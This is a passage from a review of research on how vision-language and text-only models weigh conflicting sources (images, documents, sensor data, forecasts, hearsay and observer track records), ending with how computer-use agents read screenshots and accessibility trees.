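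The predictions explained 80 to 86 per cent of the variation in the log-odds of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and 69 per cent in Gemma3-4B. A rule of always following the more confident source explained only 45 to 61 per cent, which is good evidence that these models combine the sources. A sum with both weights fixed at 1 explained 48 to 72 per cent, so the models depart from the ideal observer. Three larger models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results.

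The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out a growing share of the pixels in images and paired them with passages that became less specific. In one question about a skier, the passage at first describes the brand name Rossignol as clearly visible on the skis. Later versions make it faint, then mention only a French manufacturer, and finally drop the brand. The weights fitted to blur and scrambled words predicted the new results almost as well as weights fitted to those results. This suggests that the weights describe how the model handles a kind of material, not just how it reacts to blur.

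Log-odds between two supplied answers are only a proxy for what a model would write. The four smaller models were also asked to reason in writing before choosing. In cases where swapping the option letters did not change the choice, it matched the sign of the log-odds 75 to 82 per cent of the time. The two matched more often when the log-odds were large.

### Following text while favouring images

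With undamaged inputs, the text gave each of the four smaller models 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, depending on the model and the material. This is expected, since the passage states its answer outright and the model has to interpret the picture. But two of them, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of images on all three kinds of material. Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured text, with ratios of 1.06 to 1.45, and Gemma3-4B was close to even, at 0.96 to 1.27, although some of these smaller biases disappeared under a different fitting method. None of the larger models clearly favoured text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was about even, while Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma3-12B gave more weight to images.

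Qwen3.5-4B tended to follow text on the real-world scenes, even though it overweighted vision. Its average evidence there was 4.77 for text and 1.65 for images. The model gave each unit of image evidence about 50% more weight (0.71, against 0.48 for text), but the weighted contribution was still larger for text, at 2.27, than for images, at 1.17. On scanned documents, where a legible page is more informative, the weighted contributions were nearly equal and the model leaned slightly towards the image. The same model would therefore look text-dominated in one study and vision-dominated in another, with much the same bias in both.

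Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues reported results largely from stronger textual evidence. That is plausible, but they tested none of the LLaVA models, which showed the pattern most clearly. Basavaraj and Chandel did test two of them.

### Knowledge inertia and sensory capture

Basavaraj and Chandel applied the same sum to 2,000 questions about objects, colours and positions in photographs. Their false documents were mostly true captions with the answer replaced by a close alternative, such as a similar colour or "under" in place of "on". They measured text evidence by pairing the document with a blank grey image, and image evidence by showing the photograph without a document, at three levels of blur. Random error in these measurements makes both weights look smaller than they are. To correct for this, they asked each question with the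 two options in both orders and estimated the error from the differences between the results.

The weights define two failures. Knowledge Inertia means that the model gives text more weight than images, relative to its own evidence from each source alone. Sensory Capture is the reverse. The table shows both weights and how often the model answered correctly with a true document but switched to the false claim when the document was false.

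| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Text weight ÷ image weight | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 34.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 71.4% |

The two LLaVA models overweight text relative to images, so stronger textual evidence only partly explains their results. InternVL3 has the opposite bias and still gave up more than a third of its correct answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer proprietary model, gave up 34.1 per cent on a subset of 500 questions. Basavaraj and Chandel could not estimate how much weight it gives to text and images because its interface doesn't reveal probabilities.

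The study calls the answers in the last column "illusorily grounded" because the model seemed to rely on the image but dropped the answer when the document changed. In some cases, the model may never have been able to read the image. The results for a rule that reverts to the image-only answer imply that the four models got only 68 to 75 per cent right from clear photographs alone, compared with about 93 per cent when they also had a true document. Unreadable pictures could account for a large part of InternVL3's 34.8 per cent, but much less of the LLaVA models' 62.3 and 71.4 per cent.

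Confusingly, Basavaraj and Chandel also use the names of the two failures to sort wrong answers by what they match. Knowledge Inertia, which here means repeating a false claim from a document, covers 47 per cent of InternVL3's errors, and Sensory Capture covers 1 per cent, even though InternVL3 gives text less weight than images. Sorting errors this way therefore has the same weakness as a raw text-following rate.

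### Preferring an answer whatever its source

A model that answers "dog" when the document mentions a dog may favour that answer regardless of the document. To control for this, Basavaraj and Chandel matched items into 816 pairs with the roles reversed. For example, one item might combine a photograph of a cat with a document describing a dog, and the other a photograph of a dog with a document describing a cat. A model that follows the text would answer "dog" and then "cat", while one that follows the image would answer "cat" and then "dog". If the model answers "dog" both times, Basavaraj and Chandel attribute this to a preference for the concept.

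InternVL3 followed the image in both items in 52.0 per cent of pairs, while the smaller LLaVA model followed the text in both items in 56.5 per cent. The models named the same concept twice in 27.9 to 40.6 per cent of pairs. Basavaraj and Chandel take this as evidence that when a model appears to follow the text, it is often because it prefers one concept.

The control probably overstates concept preference. The two items use different photographs, and one may be much easier to read than the other. If the cat is half hidden and the dog is in plain view, a model that weighs its evidence perfectly could follow the text for the cat photograph and the image for the dog photograph. It would answer "dog" both times without favouring dogs. Whenever a model follows different sources in the two items, it names the same concept twice. If each model had followed the text at its observed overall rate,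 but independently from one photograph to the next, this would have happened in 42 to 48 per cent of the pairs. The actual rates for all four models were lower, at 27.9 to 40.6 per cent. These rates are therefore upper limits on concept preference, and the true share could be small.

Barua and colleagues handle the same problem question by question, by measuring the model's prior preference between the two answers and adding it to the sum. This preference averaged close to zero but varied widely between questions, most of all in Gemma3-4B. It can therefore determine individual answers while having little effect on a model's overall rate.

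### Where the studies agree and clash

Both studies find that models give each source less than its full weight when the two conflict, and that the direction of the bias depends on the model. A weighted sum accounts for 69 to 86 per cent of the variation in Barua and colleagues' study, but only 35 to 56 per cent in Basavaraj and Chandel's. Most of this difference arises because the first range uses fitted weights and the second sets both weights to 1. With both weights at 1, the range in Barua and colleagues' study is 48 to 72 per cent.

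The results for Qwen2.5-VL are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues found that it leaned strongly towards images, while Barua and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter version leaned modestly towards text and the 7-billion version leaned towards neither. The measures differ, because equal uncertainty about two sources doesn't guarantee that they provide equally strong evidence. The coloured shapes are also much simpler than photographs. No one has applied both methods to the same items, so it is unclear which difference matters.

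The estimated weights may also depend on the order of image and text in the prompt. Barua and colleagues put the image before the text, as did Basavaraj and Chandel. Li, Wang and colleagues found that models agreed more often with a picture or recording when it came last, so the models in the first two experiments might favour text less if the image followed the text. Neither of those experiments shows how much the weights would change.

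### Testing the independence assumption

Adding the two log-likelihood ratios is only correct if the sources err independently. Barua and colleagues tested whether the models combine evidence by adding it in this way. They included a third parameter for the product of the text evidence and the image evidence. If a strong image changed how much each unit of text evidence counted, this term should have improved the predictions. It explained at most 0.1 percentage points more of the variation. A random forest, a flexible method that can learn many kinds of interaction, explained at most 1.5 points more than the sum did.

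The result is good evidence that these models treat the sources as independent, but real sources often share their errors. Someone may have written a caption after looking at the same blurred photograph, or three websites may have copied one press release. Three copies of a 70 per cent statement are no more reliable than one. Even if a model weights each source fairly, adding the copies as if they were independent gives 2.54, the same figure as tripling the statement's weight, and the statement again outweighs a 90 per cent image.

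Basavaraj and Chandel's tests with many documents suggest that such dependence makes models less accurate. They placed up to 20 false documents beside the true one, all made from the same sentence with a different answer inserted. Someone who noticed that 21 nearly identical documents differed in one word would stop relying on them and look at the picture. With 20 false documents, the models got only 20 to 49 per cent right, compared with 68 to 75 per cent from the picture alone.

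The evidence that models always add their sources together is weaker for tasks other than choosing between two answers. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had nine models estimate lengths, positions and distances from text, images or both. When Llama-4 Maverick had both, its errors were smaller than those of a reliability-weighted average of its text-only and image-only estimates. A random forest also predicted its combined estimates better than a weighted average did. Ma and colleagues infer that the model combines text and images non-linearly.

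### Reliability according to the model and in fact

The calculations by Barua and colleagues and by Basavaraj and Chandel share a limitation that matters more for trust. Both measure the strength of each source's evidence by how the model responds to that source alone. They therefore test whether a model combines its two readings consistently, but not whether it treats text as strong evidence too readily. A model that treats every caption as near-certain will have very strong text evidence. If it then follows the caption over a clear image, its text weight can still be 1, and it will score as ideal.

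For Qwen3.5-4B, the text evidence averages 4.77 in log-odds, which corresponds to a source that is right more than 99 per cent of the time. The model's low text weight reduces this to 2.27, which still corresponds to a source that is right about 90 per cent of the time. These equivalents are rough, because the log-odds are averaged over the words and word pieces of each answer. But every passage in the test contradicted its image, and nothing in the experiment shows that the passages deserved so much confidence. The reconciliation of text-dominance with vision-dominance is a convincing account of how models combine evidence, but it leaves open whether they trust text too much to begin with.

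Deciding how much weight testimony should get requires comparing each source with the truth. Xie and Alanwar (2026) did this with six models in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* The models estimated the position of a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1. The image showed the marker as a dot or as an increasingly wide and noisy blob. A sentence gave the position exactly or as a range, and in the conflict trials the two sources differed by 0.05 or 0.10. They first measured each model's error when it had only the image, then calculated how much weight the image deserved.

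For numerical estimates, the ideal observer takes a weighted average of the image's estimate and the text's. If the errors of both sources follow a bell curve, the image's weight is σ_T² / (σ_I² + σ_T²), where σ_I and σ_T are the typical errors of the image and the text. An image with a typical error of 0.05 and a text with one of 0.10 would get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A sentence such as "between 0.4 and 0.6" rules out every position outside the range, which a bell curve doesn't, so Xie and Alanwar also calculated the ideal weights for that case.

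All six models gave the image more weight when it deserved more, but they adjusted too little. They made between 11 per cent (Phi-4-multimodal) and 82 per cent (Qwen3-VL-32B) of the adjustment required by the ideal for ranges. If one treats the ranges as bell curves, the best two models made 99 per cent of the required adjustment, so the size of the shortfall depends partly on how one interprets the sentence. The average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across the models, while the ideal ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. The models in this test tended to rely on text more than its accuracy justified.

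Depending on the model, 39 to 78 per cent of the answers exactly repeated the midpoint of the range in the sentence, rather than averaging the two sources. An image weight of 0.3 can therefore mean that a model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest. This may still be compatible with the finding that models blend their sources. Barua and colleagues measured the log-odds behind an answer, which can shift gradually with the evidence, while Xie and Alanwar recorded the single number that each model produced. A model may weigh both sources and still output a number that comes from only one of them.

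Some errors favoured the image. When the dot was sharp and the sentence gave an exact position, Qwen3-VL-32B put 0.70 of its weight on the image, which was too much given the sentence's precision. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-5 Mini when it estimated the straight-line distance between the two ends of a path. Its estimates were almost perfect from a written description and much worse from a picture. When it had both, it should have largely ignored the picture, but gave it too much weight. The description and the picture were of the same path, so the conflict came entirely from the model misreading the picture.

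## Experiments in text alone: measurements, eyewitness accounts and hearsay

A vision-language model may follow a sentence over a picture simply because pictures are harder for it to read. Text-only experiments reduce that difference, although a list of sensor values is still harder to interpret than a plain claim. They also let researchers vary details a picture can't easily show, such as who made an observation, how long ago, and how often that source had been right.

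### A wearer who contradicts the sensors

The most extreme result comes from the smartwatch study. Zhang and colleagues wrote 252 conflicts: 144 about what a person is doing, 48 about events in a smart home and 60 about the person's health. For an activity item, the model receives 14 values that summarise acceleration and rotation, and a sentence in which the user claims to be doing something else. It then picks one of four answers. The researchers drew the values from typical distributions for each activity rather than from recordings, and for 80 of the items they took those distributions from a public dataset.

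The table gives the percentage of items on which each model chose the sensors' answer and the percentage on which it chose the user's. On the remaining items, the model chose one of the other two options.

| Model | Activity: sensors | Activity: user | Smart home: sensors | Smart home: user | Health: sensors | Health: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 10.4 | 89.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 |
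| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 90.3 | 10.4 | 83.3 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 8.3 | 91.7 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-35B | 0.0 | 99.3 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 51.7 | 10.0 |

On the activity items, the four models gave 576 answers, of which two agreed with the sensors. No model agreed with the sensors more than 1.6 per cent of the time in either activity set. The paper's text gives the lowest rate of agreement with the user as 88.8 per cent, but its table gives 90.0. The lower figure seems to be the difference between Llama's rates of agreement with the user and with the sensors, which is 0.888.

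The smart-home results are less extreme, mainly because the largest model, Qwen3-35B, followed the event log on 18 of 48 items. With so few items, its remaining preference for the user could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the activity items that a larger model does not solve the problem. But the comparison is a weak test of size, because Qwen3-35B uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the smallest model in the study.

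On health, both Qwen models chose the sensors' answer more than three times as often as the user's. GLM-4-9B never chose the user's answer, but it was right on only a quarter of the items and chose an unsupported answer on the rest. "Reversal" therefore describes the Qwen results fairly but overstates the change in the other two models, which no longer favored the user's answers but mostly failed to use the sensors either.

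Zhang and colleagues summarise these results with an alignment index that runs from −1 to 1. The behavioural version is the share of items on which the model follows the sensors minus the share on which it follows the user. It averages −0.97 on the activity items, −0.65 on the smart-home items and +0.25 on the health items. Llama's score of −0.07 on health comes from its many answers that matched neither source, though a score near zero can also mean that a model divides its trust evenly.

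The index of −0.805 that the paper gives as its main result is a second version, calculated from the model's internal state. Let F_s be how strongly the sensor data alone push the model towards the correct answer, and F_u how strongly the claim alone pushes it towards the user's. The index is then:

(F_s − F_u) / (|F_s| + |F_u|)

The internal version of the index leaves out the model's default preference between the two answers and any effect that occurs only when both sources are present. Its sign differs from the behavioural version's in 3 of the 16 model-dataset pairs. For Qwen3-4B on the health dataset, the behavioural index is +0.40 and the internal one is −0.22, so an auditor using the internal version could conclude that the model follows the user when its answers mostly agree with the sensors.

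### Distrust or illegibility

Few people could tell walking from sitting by looking at 14 such values, and the models may have been no better at it. Two of the models got 28.6 to 40.5 per cent of items right from the sensor data alone, and these figures appear to pool all four datasets. If so, a model could reach 40.5 per cent while guessing on every activity item, as long as it got about 61 per cent of the others right.

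An ideal observer would also side with the user in that situation. A reading the observer can't interpret has a log-likelihood ratio of zero, so even a weak claim decides the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also attribute the models' preference for the user to data that are hard to read, rather than to sensible caution about sensors, which can drift and fail. They argue that a model that doubted sensors in general would doubt them in every format, whereas these models followed the health readings far more than the motion data. But the datasets differ in subject as well as format, and the health items also give the person's usual values, which make the readings easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues accept that the comparison between datasets is only suggestive.

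For a more direct test, they rewrote the sensor data in words. In the conflicts, Llama's accuracy on the activity items rose from about 1 to about 15 per cent, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 0 to between 5 and 6 per cent. A good translation should have helped much more if the only problem had been that the models couldn't read the data. However, the rewriting also raised Llama's accuracy on the health items from 5 to 25 per cent, although the numbers there already had plain labels, so it may have done more than make the data readable. The models may both fail to read the data and give the user's claim too much weight, but this experiment can't establish how much each contributes.

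The models had to answer with one of four letters, so a model that couldn't read its sensors had no way to report this. Agreeing with the user is reasonable as a guess, but it would be misleading in an application that relies on the model to consult the sensors.

### Measurements that the models can read

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) used numbers that are much easier to interpret. The models had to predict whether a risk between 0 and 1 would be above or below 0.5 in the next minute. They were given a list of timed readings, such as "12:38: 0.38", and a short description of how the risk had developed.

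Both kinds of evidence come from a hidden risk trajectory, which follows a simple rule:

next value = current value + slope + random noise

The program first decides whether the answer is high or low and picks a final value well away from the threshold, either between 0.05 and 0.15 or between 0.85 and 0.95. It then works backwards to produce 16 readings at one-minute intervals. The slope is at most 0.05 per minute in either direction and the typical noise is also 0.05, so the last reading is usually close to the final value, and a model needs little more than the end of the list to answer correctly.

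To write a description, the program checks where a trajectory starts, how steeply it rises or falls, whether it crosses the threshold and where it ends. It describes these features in stock phrases without numbers, for example that the risk "rose gradually" and settled at an elevated level. To create a conflict, it keeps the readings but describes a second trajectory, generated to have the opposite outcome. Because the researchers generate both trajectories, they can make either source correct.

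They built four kinds of conflict, with 2,000 items in each setting:

- In the baseline conflict, the readings and the description cover the same period and nothing indicates which is right.
- In the recency conflict, they cover different periods and the later one is right.
- In the reliability conflict, one source carries a sign of damage and the other is right.
- In the forecast conflict, a forecasting tool contradicts the readings or the description, and the tool is wrong.

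The study tested seven open-weight models: four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. All did very well when given only the correct source. In the baseline conflict, the Qwen3 models favoured the readings, Llama and Mistral leaned towards the description, and Gemma was the most balanced. Llama and Mistral were somewhat less accurate with the readings alone, which may explain part of their preference for the description. Among the Qwen3 models, the preference for the readings did not steadily grow or shrink with model size.

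Carletti and colleagues report these results as accuracy, but in the baseline conflict accuracy only measures which source a model prefers. A model that always followed the readings would score 100 per cent when the readings were correct and zero when the description was. The larger Qwen3 models fell below 50 per cent in some of the cases where the description was correct, but nothing in the prompt showed that it was. Their preference for the readings is also easy to defend, because the description is presented as a summary of the same minutes, and someone who found that a summary contradicted its own data would normally go with the data.

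Both this experiment and the smartwatch study tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, though perhaps in different versions. In the smartwatch study it accepted the wearer's claim on all 144 activity items, but here it favoured the numbers. This is good evidence that the model does not generally prefer statements to measurements, and it supports the view that the model could not interpret the motion data. The comparison is imperfect because the smartwatch claim came from the user, while the description of risk had no named author.

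The order of the sources mattered, as it did in the experiments with pictures and recordings. Nearly all the models followed a source more when it came last. Coming last increased the description's influence more than that of the readings, which remained influential in any position.

Changing which letter stood for "high", or which option came first, moved Qwen3-4B's accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points in the baseline conflict, but by only 1 point when the model had a single source. Qwen3-14B's accuracy moved by 5 or 6 points in the conflicts. Some of the smaller models' preferences are therefore too unstable to attribute entirely to the sources.

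### Timestamps, warnings and forecasts

Of the cues that Carletti and colleagues tested, the models used recency most consistently. They usually followed the newer source, especially when it also came last in the prompt. In one example, a patient's readings climb to 0.96 by 14:09, and a description of low risk covers 14:26 to 14:33. The question is about 14:34, so the description is the better guide even though it contains no measurement.

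The models responded less to signs of unreliability, and Carletti and colleagues infer that reliability is a weaker cue for them. But the two signs of unreliability are not equally good reasons for doubt. The researchers marked a description as unreliable by adding a note that it was based on partly corrupted data. They marked the readings as unreliable by replacing half of them with "nan", the usual code for a missing number, but missing values do not make the remaining ones wrong.

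In one of the benchmark's examples, four of eight readings remain, and the last three are 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16. The description gives the risk as high throughout, and the benchmark counts "high" as correct for the next minute, but a careful reader could reasonably answer "low". Models that kept relying on lists with half the readings missing may have noticed the gaps and judged, correctly, that the remaining numbers were still informative. Altering some readings instead of removing them would have been a better test.

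The forecasts caused the largest errors. The prompt attributes each one to an outside tool that analysed the same observations and predicted a value for the next minute. In a finance example, a description gives the risk as elevated, while the tool predicts 0.27. The prediction is testimony in the strict sense because it states a conclusion about evidence the model can examine for itself. It adds no new observation, so a model that can read the evidence has little reason to prefer the tool.

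When the observations came first and the forecast last, Qwen3 and Gemma still followed the tool so often that their accuracy was frequently close to zero. Putting the observations last helped considerably. Llama and Mistral were much less affected and often remained fairly accurate.

The Qwen3 models therefore trusted numbers over a description in one test and a tool's number over the observations in another. A preference for direct observation would explain only the first result. The models may instead prefer whatever comes closest to stating the answer as a number, which would explain both. Gemma fits this explanation less well, since it had no strong preference for numbers in the baseline conflict.

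Following the tool was partly excusable, because forecasting tools often use methods that a language model can't reproduce, and the prompt included no information about how this one had performed. In these trajectories, however, a jump from high risk to low within a minute would be very unlikely, and the observations alone were enough for the models to answer correctly.

### The same fact as hearsay

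These conflicts all involve two sources, but a model's treatment of testimony can also be tested by giving it a single piece of information and changing only how that information was obtained. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, did this with short scenes based on photo captions. Each scene comes with a statement that may or may not be true of it, and people had written one sentence that makes the statement more likely and another that makes it less likely. Jhang gives the example of wet ground and passers-by with umbrellas, which suggest rain. News of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that inference.

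The model first gave the probability of the statement from the scene alone. In separate calls, it gave the probability again after one of the extra sentences, which began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang measured how far each extra sentence moved the probability in the direction it should have, counting moves in the opposite direction as negative.

The main test used 240 scenes for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B and half of them for GPT-6.1 Sol, which Jhang ran through OpenAI's Codex tool. When the sentence was something the model had "learned", the three models' answers moved by an average of 18.6, 20.0 and 25.3 percentage points. Hearsay wording reduced the movement by 2.0, 4.8 and 5.4 points. Across this and later tests, the reduction was statistically significant in 13 of 15 configurations, and in those it ranged from 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions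 were gpt-oss-120b, with a reduction of 0.9 points, and Qwen3.5-4B, whose answers moved slightly more after hearsay.

Whether a reduction of this size is too small depends on how often anonymous speakers are right. Suppose a true report has its full effect and a false one leaves the probability unchanged. A speaker who is right 80 per cent of the time should then produce 80 per cent of the full effect. By that calculation, Qwen3-8B treated "someone" as right 89 per cent of the time, OLMo-2 76 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol 79 per cent. Those rates are high for a stranger but plausible for everyday remarks. The human annotators recorded only the direction of each change, so Jhang makes no claim about how large it should have been.

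Hearsay also made models more likely to move the wrong way, so a uniform discount doesn't fully describe the results. The share of wrong-way moves rose from 14.6 to 17.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 16.3 to 22.1 for OLMo-2 and from 9.2 to 11.7 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Some sentences may have the wrong direction label, since Jhang checked 20 similar ones by hand and disagreed with three labels. But the same sentences appeared in both wordings, so labelling errors alone would not produce an increase. Perhaps models sometimes treat "someone said that" as a hint that the claim is doubtful.

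The results also differ between sentences that support the statement and sentences that undermine it, which the average does not show. For seven of the configurations, the table gives, in percentage points, the average movement in the expected direction after a "learned" sentence and how much smaller it was after "someone said that".

| Model | Supporting: movement when "learned" | Supporting: lost as hearsay | Undermining: movement when "learned" | Undermining: lost as hearsay |
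|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.9 | 0.9 | 21.3 | 3.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 14.4 | 9.7 | 25.6 | −0.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.9 | 2.6 | 24.7 | 8.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.8 | 1.7 | 17.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25.4 | 1.4 | 18.6 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.9 | 1.4 | 26.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 27.9 | 3.0 | 28.7 | 5.2 |

The proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discounted hearsay mostly when it undermined the statement. GPT-6.1 Sol moved a third less on undermining hearsay but only a tenth less on supporting hearsay. This may be reasonable, because a stranger's remark that clashes with the scene is more likely to be mistaken than one that fits it. OLMo-2 discounted only supporting hearsay, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b barely discounted either kind. Jhang noticed the pattern after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

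The answer format sometimes mattered more than the source. In another condition, each model gave five weighted estimates instead of one, and Jhang averaged them. This reduced how far the estimate moved after "learned" sentences by 7.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 13.7 for OLMo-2, several times the effect of hearsay. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the reduction was 2.5 points, less than half the effect of hearsay.

Turkish verb endings show how a speaker knows something, which English can leave out. One past-tense ending typically indicates that the speaker witnessed the event, and another that the speaker heard about it or inferred it. Jhang cites an experiment by Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) that used these endings. The human participants consistently considered the source's credibility, but its effect on language models was unstable and often opposite to the expected direction. So models may give modestly less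 weight to English claims marked "someone said that" because of the explicit phrase, and may not do the same for subtler markers of hearsay.

### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

A model that fails to discount a poor source may not have detected that the source is poor, or it may have detected this but not used it in its judgement. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated these possibilities by testing 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In each scenario, observers report facts such as where an object is or who has it, and the text states how many of each observer's earlier reports were correct.

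In the central test, two observers disagree. One was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. In one call, the model says which observer has the better record. In a separate call, it decides which report to believe. The researchers then swap the two records, leave everything else unchanged and ask again. The swap effect is the change in how often the model believes the second observer:

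swap effect = P(believes second observer | second has better record) − P(believes second observer | first has better record)

If only two answers are possible, a source that is right seven times in eight adds ln 7 = 1.95 to the log-odds of its answer, and one that is right half the time adds nothing. Unless something else favours one report, an ideal observer would always believe the source with the better record, and the swap effect would be 100 points. The effect would be 0 for a model that ignored the records.

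The table shows the eight models that identified the better record at least 98 per cent of the time, on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns come from a related test, in which one observer reports on an earlier event and the other on a later one. They show how many percentage points more likely a model was to believe a report when it described the later event, and when it came last in the text.

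| Model | Identifies better record (%) | Swap effect | Effect of later event | Effect of last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 87.0 | −1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 58.0 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 52.3 | 43.7 |
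| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 8.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the observer with the better record, and GPT-6 Sol did about as well. Swapping the observers' records had no effect on which one Qwen3.8-27B sided with, but it changed GPT-6 Sol's judgement every time. A test that only asked the models to rate their sources would have shown almost no difference between them.

The Qwen models knew the records less well than the first column suggests. In a further test, Qwen3.5-27B recalled both observers' exact scores only 54.5 per cent of the time, and it never recognised when their records were equal. But vague knowledge does not explain the missing effect, because a model only has to know which observer is better to prefer that one. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better observer both before and after the swap, its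 swap effect was still only 0.7 points.

Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap between developers. The researchers ran the open-weight Qwen models without a reasoning step and the proprietary models with their providers' usual settings. A model that reasons before answering has a chance to bring up the track record. These differences can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.4 also ran with its provider's settings and had a swap effect of only 6.3 points.

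Models that ignored track records still took sources into account in other ways. In another set of tests, a second message supported the same conclusion as the first. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating the same report changed the choices by 2.0 points, and having another speaker pass on the same observation changed them by 5.7. When the second speaker's message came from a separate observation, the choices changed by a further 58.7 points. The corresponding change for GPT-5.4 was 75.0 points. Both models thus treated two independent observations as stronger evidence than one observation reported twice, as an ideal observer would.

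This contrasts with the trial in which up to 20 near-identical false documents misled models about a photograph. Those models had to infer from the wording that the documents shared an origin, whereas these scenarios state it. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 was less discriminating. Repetition alone shifted its choices by 17.3 points, compared with 27.0 for a separate observation.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the track records. They repeated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, arranged them in a ledger, or combined the ledger with a general rule for weighing evidence. The rule did not reveal the answer. They used irrelevant text of similar length as a control. The swap effects, now over all 500 scenarios, were as follows.

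| Model | Original prompt | Facts repeated | Ledger | Ledger with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

Repeating the facts helped, even though the models could already answer questions about them. Arranging the facts in a ledger made no clear further difference. The rule had by far the largest effect, which suggests that the two models had the information but did not treat it as a reason to believe one observer over the other. The third model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not have a swap effect above 0.6 points in any version. The rule did make it more responsive to whether reports came from separate observations, so it had not ignored the added text.

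The improvement also varied between cues. With the rule, Qwen3.5-27B responded less to which event was later than it did with the ledger alone, but more than it did with the original prompt. Even with the rule, swapping the records changed only about two-thirds of the judgements that should have changed according to the ideal observer's calculation.

In a final version of the scenarios, the prompt also included a one-sentence record, described as trusted, of what was true at the time in question. Most of the models then answered correctly in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, including models that had ignored the observers' track records. The models could not check this trusted record, so their accuracy depended on accepting the prompt's description of it.

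## Software agents that read both a screen and its code

The models in that last test had no way to check the trusted record. Many agents that operate a computer, by contrast, receive both a picture of the screen and a text description of it, so they could check one against the other. Such an agent works in a loop. At each step, the software around the model supplies the task and a new observation of the screen. The model chooses an action, such as a click, and the software carries it out and waits briefly before observing again.

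The text description these agents read is usually either a web page's document object model (DOM) or the shorter accessibility tree, which browsers and operating systems maintain for screen readers. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of a button that is three nested elements in the DOM but a single entry, named "Submit", in the tree. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field for a total weight takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree.

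Developers have good reason to give agents the text of a screen's accessibility tree. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) compares agents that read only this tree with agents that read only a screenshot. The agents that read the tree succeeded at least as often in every application domain, but neither kind completed more than a third of the tasks in any domain.

Existing agents differ in what they read. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) say that OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents based on Claude and Gemini read screenshots. Browser Use, an open-source agent, reads the DOM, and AutoGen's WebSurfer relies on the accessibility tree. OpenAI's Atlas browser uses the labels that websites supply for screen readers, according to documentation that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The main protocol of *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, gives agents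 only screenshots. Errors in a page's underlying structure can therefore mislead only some of the agents in use.

### How the screen and its description come apart

Many of the mismatches arise when the page changes between the moment software captures its structure and the moment it takes the screenshot. Li, Baechler and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale*, measured the mismatches in 59,555 Android screens. After automatic rules removed elements with obvious faults, such as a label marking them as invisible, fifteen workers compared the remaining elements with the screenshots. They found at least one invalid element on 37.4 per cent of the screens, and about one invalid element for every eight valid ones.

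Only some of these were ghost elements, which appear in the structure but not on the screen. The count also includes elements whose recorded outline covers only part of the visible object, and greyed-out background elements that a user can't click. Greyed-out elements can also cause errors. In one *A11y-Compressor* case, a privacy dialog blocked a flight-booking page, and an agent that read only the tree kept trying to use the page behind it.

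Other mismatches have nothing to do with timing. An icon has no text of its own, so the tree depends on a short name that the app's developer writes for it. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) notes that developers have long done this poorly. The name is testimony, since it is the developer's claim about what the icon shows. *WebFovea* (2026) describes websites where the DOM contains rarely used characters that the site's custom font displays as digits. *Tactile* (2026), a toolkit for computer-using agents, lists missing, incorrect and stale accessibility data among its limitations.

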